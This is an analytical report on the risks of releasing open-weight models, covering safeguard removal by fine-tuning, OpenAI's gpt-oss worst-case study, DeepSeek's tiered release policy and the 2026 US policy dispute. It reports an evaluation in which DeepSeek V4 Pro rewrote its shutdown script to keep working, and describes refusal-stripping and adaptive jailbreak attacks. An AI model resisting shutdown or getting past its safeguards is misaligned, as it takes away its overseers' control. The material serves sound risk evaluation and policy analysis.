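A developer who tests only the released version would miss this growth. The released models' combined scores stayed below 0.05 at every size, except for Llama 3.3 70B, which complied unusually often even as released. Raw accuracy also understates the growth, because random guessing gets 25% on WMDP. After a standard correction for guessing, accuracy is about 40% for the smallest model and about 80% for the largest.

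The product is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It overestimates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. Removing safeguards can also damage a model in ways that multiple-choice questions don't detect. One of the two removal methods lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in the larger models, while the other did no obvious harm.

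A safety gap also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it only measures the difference between that model with its safeguards and without them. A model with no refusal training would have no gap, even if it could give detailed help with weapons. When the gap is large, the model might still add nothing to what attackers can already download.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared a version stripped of its safeguards with other companies' models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find the most harm that a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They assumed that the attacker had machine-learning expertise, access to specialist data and at least $1 million worth of computing time, but could not train a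 comparable model from scratch. That budget is at least 5,000 times the roughly $200 that each attack in *Deep Ignorance* would have cost.

The researchers then trained the model as an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training tools. Some of the training rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. The rest aimed to make it as good as possible at either computer security or biology, with access to a web browser for biology. They called the whole process malicious fine-tuning and did not release the resulting models.

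OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, provided a fixed level for comparison. A model counts as "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed its closed model o3 below that level and treated the newer ChatGPT Agent as having reached it.

Four biology tests produced these results.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with other open models |
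|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | 54% | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | No clear difference from Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1-0528 or Qwen3 |
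| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose errors in protocols that aren't available online | Set by 12 scientists with PhDs | Clearly better than all three |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts. A test of the released model would have shown none of that ability. On debugging protocols, the fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts. It scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests.

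SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

The security training achieved much less. The model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a specially prepared system, and was then tested on a separate professional-level set. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints.

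Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, and less often because it lacked security knowledge. Extra security training could do little to fix these problems, since the model had already been trained extensively to work independently.

An attacker could also just let the model try again. The researchers estimated the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts with

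$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ allows for retries that repeat the same mistakes. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. Their fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. That many might be practical for someone searching published source code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone who has to stay unnoticed inside a company's network.

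Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI counted this among its reasons for releasing the model. The company was evaluating its own model, and SecureBio's tests were the main outside check. But the paper states its assumptions about the attacker and compares the result with named rival models, so other researchers can challenge its conclusion.

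The security findings were soon out of date. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic had reported by April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became open in November, exploited most of the recently disclosed flaws in the company's own test.

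### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small two weeks later. The company's own tests covered weapons and hacking, other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts that combined text, images and audio in 17 languages. In each area, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

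Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI studied conversations with vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme against its users or sabotage their work.

The company also estimated the models' worst-case abilities by fine-tuning versions whose refusals had been suppressed. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the smaller model.

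The kinds of test are similar to OpenAI's, but the model cards make the conclusion harder to check. They list scores for the released models but not for the versions with suppressed refusals. They also don't define how much added risk would be material. Readers of the cards alone can't tell whether Inkling was far below the best open models on dangerous tasks or nearly level with them.

Thinking Machines notes that a model no more capable than its rivals may still make the same harmful ability easier to use, so the company also considered how accessible and customisable Inkling was. For example, Inkling-Small scored 40 on a general index of ability, against 41 for Inkling, but its compressed version can run on one Nvidia B300 GPU, while Inkling's needs four. A test of peak ability would show almost no difference between the two models, though many more people can afford to run Inkling-Small.

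### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. Both companies used it to defend their decisions, and the full argument has five steps.

1. Somebody will remove the safeguards, so the abilities of the stripped model are what count.
2. Tests before release come close to finding the most that an attacker could get out of it.
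3. An attacker who couldn't have this model would use the best one already available.
4. The stripped model is hardly more useful for serious harm than that alternative.
5. Publishing it therefore adds little risk, and the benefits are worth that much.

The thousands of stripped models on Hugging Face are good evidence for the first step. Some people would still give more weight to refusals. A 2026 article on terrorism in CTC Sentinel, a journal published at West Point, agrees that capability sets the upper limit of the threat, but argues that guardrails are the fairest basis for judging a model because developers can test and improve them between releases. This makes sense for hosted chatbots and for open models that people use unmodified. It works less well when the deployer can remove the guardrails, and the article also raises the question of whether a model with dangerous latent abilities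 and weak guardrails should be released at all.

The third step depends on what "available" means. OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss with o3 partly to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model through clever prompting. But OpenAI can monitor o3's users, and someone who switches to a downloaded model escapes that monitoring, even if the model is slightly worse. The comparison with o3 is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss was below the High level than that its release added little risk. The relevant comparison for added risk is with models that people could already download.

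On that comparison, the fourth step mostly held for gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where even the version without malicious fine-tuning clearly beat the other open models. This is one reason OpenAI's researchers described a small increase in risk rather than none.

No capability test can establish the last step, because it requires weighing a risk against benefits of a different kind. Thinking Machines values open weights because they let people inspect and revise a developer's choices, and because they keep expertise from becoming concentrated in a few laboratories. Someone could agree about the size of the risk and still think those benefits are too small to justify it.

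### Attackers who do better than the testers

The tests may underestimate what a richer or more patient attacker could achieve, which would undermine the second step. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this. Their training data was limited and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools and didn't try to restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of its training data. A government could spend far more than they assumed.

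They also have some evidence that more effort wouldn't have helped much. They tried several other ways of raising the security scores, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking the model's most common answer over many attempts didn't help. Much of the improvement there came from ending refusals and adding a browser, neither of which needs a government's budget. But these results suggest a limit only for the methods they tried. Qi and colleagues broke RepNoise and TAR partly with small changes that the original teams hadn't tested.

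A better reply is that the comparison was already biased toward making gpt-oss look more dangerous than other open models. The researchers gave gpt-oss special training and tools but mostly tested the others as they were, so the others' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. That makes it less likely that gpt-oss had a large lead that the tests missed.

This reply defends the claim about marginal risk but not the claim about the absolute level. If a skilled attacker could get ten more points out of every open model, the differences between the models would stay the same, but all would be more dangerous than measured. A model that seemed just below the High level might be above it.

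### When every release raises the baseline

Once released, an open model becomes part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison. Suppose a new model may score up to 4 points higher than the best existing one on a test of dangerous knowledge, which is roughly gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek in SecureBio's tests. Suppose also that serious danger begins 30 points above today's best score. Eight releases could take open models past that level, even though each developer could truthfully report that its model added very little to what was already available.

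Wallace and colleagues warn of this possibility and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The two conditions can be written together. If $m$ is the stripped model's score, $b$ the best score among models people can already download, $\delta$ the largest acceptable increase and $T$ a fixed ceiling, a developer should publish only if

$$m \le b + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad m \le T.$$

The first condition gets looser each time $b$ rises, but the second doesn't. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss met both, because its biology results were below o3's on average and o3 was below High. Thinking Machines relied mainly on the first condition, reasoning that its models weren't the most capable at the frontier, so the main question was whether they would add to the risk from existing open models.

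The baseline has been rising quickly. On 5 November 2026, 14 weeks after Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines introduced Inkling 2 Small. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it scored 31 on the version of a general index then in use, compared with 13 for its predecessor. On one test of automated office-style tasks, the score rose from 5% to 46%. These are general abilities, so dangerous ones may not have grown at the same rate. The new model also uses about four times as much text to complete a task. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company kept the weights closed at first and planned to publish them the following week, once outside testers had finished.

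Defenders of the marginal test reply that one developer's restraint achieves little if others will publish similar models anyway. This is often true for any single release, but every company can say the same about the others. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models were part of the baseline for gpt-oss, which was then part of the baseline for Inkling. Even if each company's reasoning is sound, their releases can together lead to a level of risk that none of them would have chosen.

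A fixed ceiling avoids that drift, but once any developer has published a model above $T$, the ceiling forbids later models that would add no danger. Careful developers would then give up the benefits of openness without making anyone much safer. The ceiling does the most good before any developer has crossed it, and only if nearly all those who could cross it hold back.

A given score can also become less dangerous if software companies fix flaws in their products or governments improve their defences against disease. Thinking Machines therefore asks whether the world is ready for a model as well as whether the model is safe, and suggests that a model held back today might be safe to publish later. Better defences would justify raising $T$, but only after someone had shown that they had improved.

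### Tools that arrive after the release

Published weights stay the same, but the software used with them improves, which can make the model more dangerous after release. Tests before release can cover only the tools that exist at the time, and a developer who later learns of the increased danger can't withdraw the model.

The gpt-oss study gives some reason to worry about this. A web browser was one of the two main sources of improvement in biology. In security, the model failed most often because it managed time badly or had trouble with tools, and better supporting software might partly correct both problems. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier work in which software that tracked progress and divided up tasks made models better at hacking. Their results therefore show what gpt-oss could do with the tools of August 2025, and it may be able to do more with today's.

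The usual reply is that new tools help new models at least as much. By the time somebody builds better hacking software, attackers can probably download a stronger model to use with it, so the old one no longer adds to the risk. This argument is persuasive for a model a year or two old, if open models keep improving as fast as Inkling did.

But it works only because the baseline keeps rising. If developers stopped publishing stronger models, perhaps in response to the previous objection, an old model could remain the best one available for years. Each new tool would then increase the danger from a release that had looked safe when its developer tested it.

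A developer could allow for this by setting a lower ceiling at release, leaving room for gains that later tools might bring. If better tools could add 10 points over a model's useful life, for example, the model would have to score at least 10 points below $T$. Nobody can yet reliably predict how many points later tools will add. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists measuring and forecasting risk among the subjects for which outside researchers can get up to $50,000 in computing credits.

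## DeepSeek's rule for releasing weights

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes R1, now judges its releases partly by comparison with rival models and partly against a fixed ceiling. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of how it decides whether to release a model's weights. It still intends to publish weights, arguing that this speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect its models and lets organisations keep their data on their own machines.

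### Separate approval for the service and the weights

DeepSeek offers its models through its website, through an API that lets other companies' programs use them, and as downloads. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that approval of a model for the hosted service will no longer imply approval for download. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the company has less control over how people use a model once the weights are public, and that the guardrails on its servers don't come with the download. China's proposed export rules also treat online access to a model differently from transfer of the model, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports.

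The technology journalist 程 (2026) writes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek's testers ask what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. The last answer depends on the channel.

DeepSeek therefore tests candidates for open release with the service's safeguards switched off. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 刘 both report that it tests every candidate this way, but 程 lists the test among the extra conditions for more capable models.

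This test seems weaker than those OpenAI and Thinking Machines ran on their open models. Those companies also suppressed the models' refusals, whereas press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention switching off only the external guardrails. Unless DeepSeek also tests a version without refusals, its results will show what an ordinary user can get from the downloaded model but understate what an attacker could get.

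### Four areas and three tiers

The policy covers four kinds of risk:

- **Cyberattacks.** The model makes it easier to break into computer systems.
- **Chemical and biological risks.** It helps someone design or develop a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation.** It persuades or deceives people on a large scale.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model, perhaps because it copies or improves itself.

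In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with frontier models, mainly closed ones offered through an API. Based on this comparison, it assigns the new model to one of three tiers.

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | What publishing the weights requires | Ethics committee approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety assessment | No |
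| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without guardrails, and considering a staged release | Yes |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin | Yes |

The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams and can invite outside experts when necessary. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

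A red line is a level of risk that the company won't accept, whatever other developers have released. DeepSeek takes its categories of red line from a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards have done their work. If $R$ is the residual risk and $T$ the red line, the margin is

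$$T - R.$$

For a download, $R$ should count only safeguards that still work on the deployer's machine. The margin must also be judged against the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose the red line is at 70 and DeepSeek estimates the residual risk at 60, give or take 15. The true risk could then be 75, which is over the line. DeepSeek's assessors have to record how uncertain they are and why, along with the likelihood and severity of each harm. But the company relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limits, so the policy leaves open whether an estimate 10 below the red line would be low enough.

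### An invented model that is good at hacking

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software but knows little biology. Its testers score it out of 100 in each area. (Real classifications would be less tidy.)

| Area | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | 75 | 35 | L1 |
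| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 65 | 45 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 38 | L1 |

The new model averages 47, while the best open-weight scores average 51. If the rule used the average, DeepSeek would treat the model as an unremarkable release, even though it is better at hacking than any model people can already download. DeepSeek can't release the model's weak biology skills without its strong hacking skills, because both are in the same weights, so it has to treat the whole release according to the hacking score.

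DeepSeek could still offer the model on its own service, behind filters. Before publishing the weights, it would have to analyse the hacking risk against its red line, test the model without the filters and get the committee's approval. The policy also favours safeguards that keep working after release, which would be a reason to remove security material from the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

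The committee would also have to consider releasing the model in stages. DeepSeek might first give the weights to a few security companies so that they could look for problems and repair vulnerable software. This could be useful, but DeepSeek still couldn't reverse the final public release.

If further training raises the hacking score to 82, the model is at the frontier in that area. Despite the low biology score, DeepSeek then can't publish the weights unless its analysis finds a safety margin.

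Alternatively, DeepSeek leaves the model at 70 and waits. Six months later, a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 at hacking. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although its hacking ability hasn't changed. This follows from the marginal-risk argument, but it also means the fixed part of the policy stops applying once open models in general become more dangerous.

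DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. According to 程, its risk estimates record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release to risk. DeepSeek could use the cumulative figure to stop a series of small increases, if it is willing to hold back an L1 model on that basis.

### V4 Pro and the shutdown script

About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI released an evaluation of V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model DeepSeek had launched on 13 August. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek commissioned the work but had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests, and the two agreed the fee in advance. Concordia used 36 evaluations, which Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) divides into 16 tests of capability, 13 of the model's tendencies and 7 of its resistance to attack. Concordia tested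 the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails.

*DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes an evaluation of whether the model would let itself be shut down. The model worked on a task in a simulated work environment that contained a script, a short program that would switch it off when the task was finished. The model rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. In one case without guardrails, it made the script print "shutdown suppressed" and kept working.

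Concordia doesn't give the number of cases in its public summary, so the gap is hard to interpret. With 25 cases of each kind, the model would have rewritten the script 10 times without guardrails and 3 times with them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. With 200 cases of each kind, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Faisal also reports that in 80% of the runs without guardrails, the model showed signs of knowing it was in a test. This might make it behave better than usual, because it expects to be watched, or worse, because it treats the situation as a puzzle. Concordia advises caution in interpreting the result, so 40% is not a forecast of how often the model would resist shutdown in ordinary use. But the behaviour may not be limited to this test. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*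 (2026) reported that a Chinese AI safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model could disable software intended to shut it down.

If the two percentages are roughly right, the guardrails prevented 70% of the rewrites, and someone who downloads the model doesn't get that protection. Most deployers would want it, since a company running V4 Pro on its own servers presumably wants to be able to turn the model off. The risk here is an accident, and a deployer that knows about it can prevent it fairly easily by adding its own guardrails or putting the shutdown control somewhere the model has no permission to edit.

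Concordia also tested deliberate misuse by attacking the model with prompts that adapted to its refusals. The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, one of the areas where Concordia was most worried about misuse. But an attacker with a downloaded copy can run the model without the guardrails. The attackers in these tests could only write prompts, so even the scores without guardrails may overstate the model's safety.

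Concordia judged V4 Pro's dangerous abilities to be weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored higher than human experts or other human test-takers on some biology tests, and Concordia thought it might help with tasks such as finding out why a laboratory procedure had failed.

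If DeepSeek had applied its new tiers to these findings, V4 Pro would probably have been L1 in all four areas. DeepSeek could then have published the weights without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, despite the shutdown result. The policy requires testers to look at a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so an L1 model could still fail its safety assessment. But the tiers determine how much scrutiny a model gets, and they seem to depend mostly on ability. Concordia warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk", which is a good reason not to set the level of scrutiny by comparing abilities alone.

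### What the policy commits DeepSeek to

DeepSeek's firmest commitments are about procedure. It has to classify each model by area, get the committee's approval for releases in the upper two tiers, and keep the teams that evaluate models separate from those that release them. It also promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. In the card, DeepSeek has to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, list the areas it assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why it is releasing the model.

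DeepSeek makes the most important judgements itself: how dangerous a model is, whether a safeguard will last and how large the safety margin has to be. It has to document the margin for an L3 model but hasn't promised to publish the full analysis. The committee that reviews releases consists mainly of people from DeepSeek, some of whom work on the models and products under review. 刘 doubts that AI companies will always follow their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek can also revise the policy, since it is an internal framework.

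DeepSeek paid Concordia for a report whose most striking result was embarrassing, which is some evidence that the company will accept unwelcome findings. But Concordia also helped write the framework behind the red lines, so it would be useful to have evaluators who did not work on the framework and were not hired by DeepSeek.

Outsiders can check more of this policy than they could if DeepSeek kept its weights closed. Anyone with enough computing power can download a released model, run it without guardrails and compare it with other open-weight models in the same four areas. Researchers can also fine-tune away its refusals, which would show whether DeepSeek's tests had missed much. If they found that an L1 model was clearly better at hacking than other open-weight models, DeepSeek would have to explain the classification, but the weights would already be public.

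Decisions not to publish are much harder to check. If DeepSeek offers a model on its website and never releases the weights, the model may have failed the red-line analysis, or the company may expect to earn more by keeping it closed.

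## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

DeepSeek's policy came late in a year when US officials repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. In June, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A month later, the argument over Chinese models became public.

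### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that the model ranked third on one independent index of ability and second on another. Kimi K3 was also much cheaper to use than comparable models.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had revived efforts to stop US companies from using such models. In 2025 officials had considered four measures:

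- putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List
- issuing a security warning about them
- letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- using supply-chain rules against the models

Officials who wanted to keep regulation from slowing innovation had blocked all four, but some of those officials had since left. Even so, the news site's sources thought purchasing rules and public pressure were more likely than an outright ban.

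On 24 July, 25 companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argued that open models lower costs, let organisations keep control of their data and help defenders find weaknesses. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell the leading closed models, hadn't signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

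Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning US businesses from using open-weights models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

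Amodei supported three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter, but not with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

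Someone can oppose a ban on open models and still want to block particular releases. Suppose a model gives real help with biological weapons once its refusals are removed. A company could still offer it behind filters, but it couldn't safely publish the weights. A mandatory test could therefore stop more open models than closed ones, even if the same rules applied to both. Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails the test.

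Anthropic would probably benefit from such a difference. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition. The law firm Mishcon de Reya added that Anthropic's worry about China is about which state has powerful AI, and that this may be sound US policy but isn't a safety argument. The letter's signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. These interests are reasons to check each side's claims, but they don't make either side wrong.

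### From August to December

The administration's next steps did not include a ban. Its testing framework, which officials showed to companies on 4 August, left out open models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. China's Ministry of Commerce had flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET).

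In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds that the rule and stronger defences against distillation were delaying Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

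Officials were also discussing a much milder measure, which would make US companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters, 2026). It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

These measures might slow the release of new models or discourage people from using them, but they don't affect weights that people already have. They also apply to a model because of where it comes from, whether or not it is dangerous.

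### The argument for restriction

The safety argument doesn't depend on a model's nationality. It has three premises:

1. Deployers can remove a published model's safeguards.
2. A developer can't undo a release.
3. Some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone.

If all three are true, developers should not publish the weights of a model with those capabilities. The argument does not apply to weaker models. It also holds only if withholding the weights would keep those capabilities from people who would misuse them, which is often the hardest part to defend.

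### Hosted models can lose their safeguards too

Strong evidence supports the first premise, including the thousands of models on public sites that have been stripped of their safeguards. But an attacker doesn't always need the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and the ten-example experiment that Gomes cites worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on the open Llama-2. On this view, restricting downloads blocks only one way to get a model without safeguards.

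A company that hosts a model can screen a customer's training examples, test the fine-tuned model, monitor its use and shut it down. The covert attacks in TamperBench imitated attempts to get past such screening, so these checks will sometimes fail. Even then, the company can close the customer's account, so a model fine-tuned on its servers is still easier to control than a downloaded one.

Developers of open models can reply that filtering training data still helps after someone removes a model's refusals, at least for virology. Amodei also mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have worked on, as a possible way to make open models safer.

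### Permanence protects users as well as attackers

In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A government can have this much control over a hosted model, but no order could disable an open model that people have already downloaded.

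For many users, that is a reason to prefer open weights. Businesses that had built software on Fable 5 abruptly lost access to it, but they would have kept a model they had downloaded. If a rule made every model easy to withdraw, all users would depend on the provider and its government.

Defenders of restriction can accept this and still argue for waiting, because a developer can publish later but can't take weights back. Let $p$ be the chance that a model is dangerous, $H$ the net harm from publishing it if it is, and $b$ the benefit of having a safe model a year earlier. If a year of testing on a hosted version would reveal the danger without causing much harm, waiting is better when

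$$pH > (1-p)\,b.$$

If the harm would be 50 times the year's benefit, a 5% chance of danger justifies waiting (2.5 against 0.95), but a 1% chance doesn't (0.5 against 0.99). People who agree that a release is permanent can therefore disagree about whether to wait because they estimate $p$ or $H$ differently. $H$ should include only the marginal risk, which may be close to zero.

### Whether wide access helps defenders

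The signatories' main reply to the third premise is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. They also describe closed models as single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Some security experts make a related argument about closed models. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the June order, according to The Next Web.

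Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee it is harmless. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. Those incidents were the developers' failures, however, and publishing the weights would not have prevented them.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how quickly defenders can act. Software flaws are relatively quick to repair. In biology, Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This makes the argument for withholding weights stronger for biology than for hacking, where a ban could also take useful tools from defenders.

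The argument also applies only to models that have the dangerous capability. On 23 July, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, which found its hacking ability significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The model that started the dispute was therefore a poor example of the danger from hacking. But Moonshot's next version, K3.1 Pro, was much better at exploiting software flaws, so the finding was outdated after about three months.

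### Substitutes and unsupervised use

If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing their most dangerous models, attackers could still download Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that there is "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese models. Restricting only American models might therefore achieve little and lose American developers customers.

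Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. DeepSeek's new policy is a small sign that Chinese developers may sometimes hold weights back, though it is voluntary and doesn't bind other developers.

Gomes argues that restriction could make matters worse by pushing people from auditable services to foreign providers, smuggled chips and unapproved tools. As evidence, Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

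That survey shows that people break workplace rules, but it covers public AI tools in general and doesn't measure what would happen if governments restricted open weights. The argument is strongest against bans on use. If the US banned companies from running Qwen, an employee could still download it and run it unnoticed. But if a developer never publishes a model's weights, nobody can run them in secret unless someone steals them. Restricting publication could still push some people to use a weaker or foreign model out of sight, but it would also limit what they could do. Gomes expects less of this displacement if governments pair restrictions with subsidised access to monitored services.

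Restriction would also harm people with no interest in weapons. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The retests of RepNoise and TAR, for instance, needed models that researchers could download. Hospitals and law firms would have fewer ways to use AI while keeping their records on their own machines. Governments without the hardware to train a model can adapt an open-weight one instead. This matters because only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer GPUs, according to figures that Gomes cites.

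### Policies between a ban and unrestricted release

The policies on offer differ in whether they need a safeguard to keep working after someone has downloaded the model.

| Policy | Does it depend on the safeguard surviving? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Yes, if the model would be dangerous without it | Nothing stops the release of a dangerous model |
| Release below a capability threshold | No, if testers measure the model without its safeguards | Tests can miss abilities, and later tools can add to them |
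| Staged access | Not while the model is hosted, but possibly once the weights are public | A rival may publish a similar model first |
| Liability or licence terms | No | Anonymous and foreign users are hard to sue |
| Hardware controls | Yes, because the chip's protection has to hold | Owners can attack the chip or use older ones |
| Investment in society's defences | No | Some defences take years to build |

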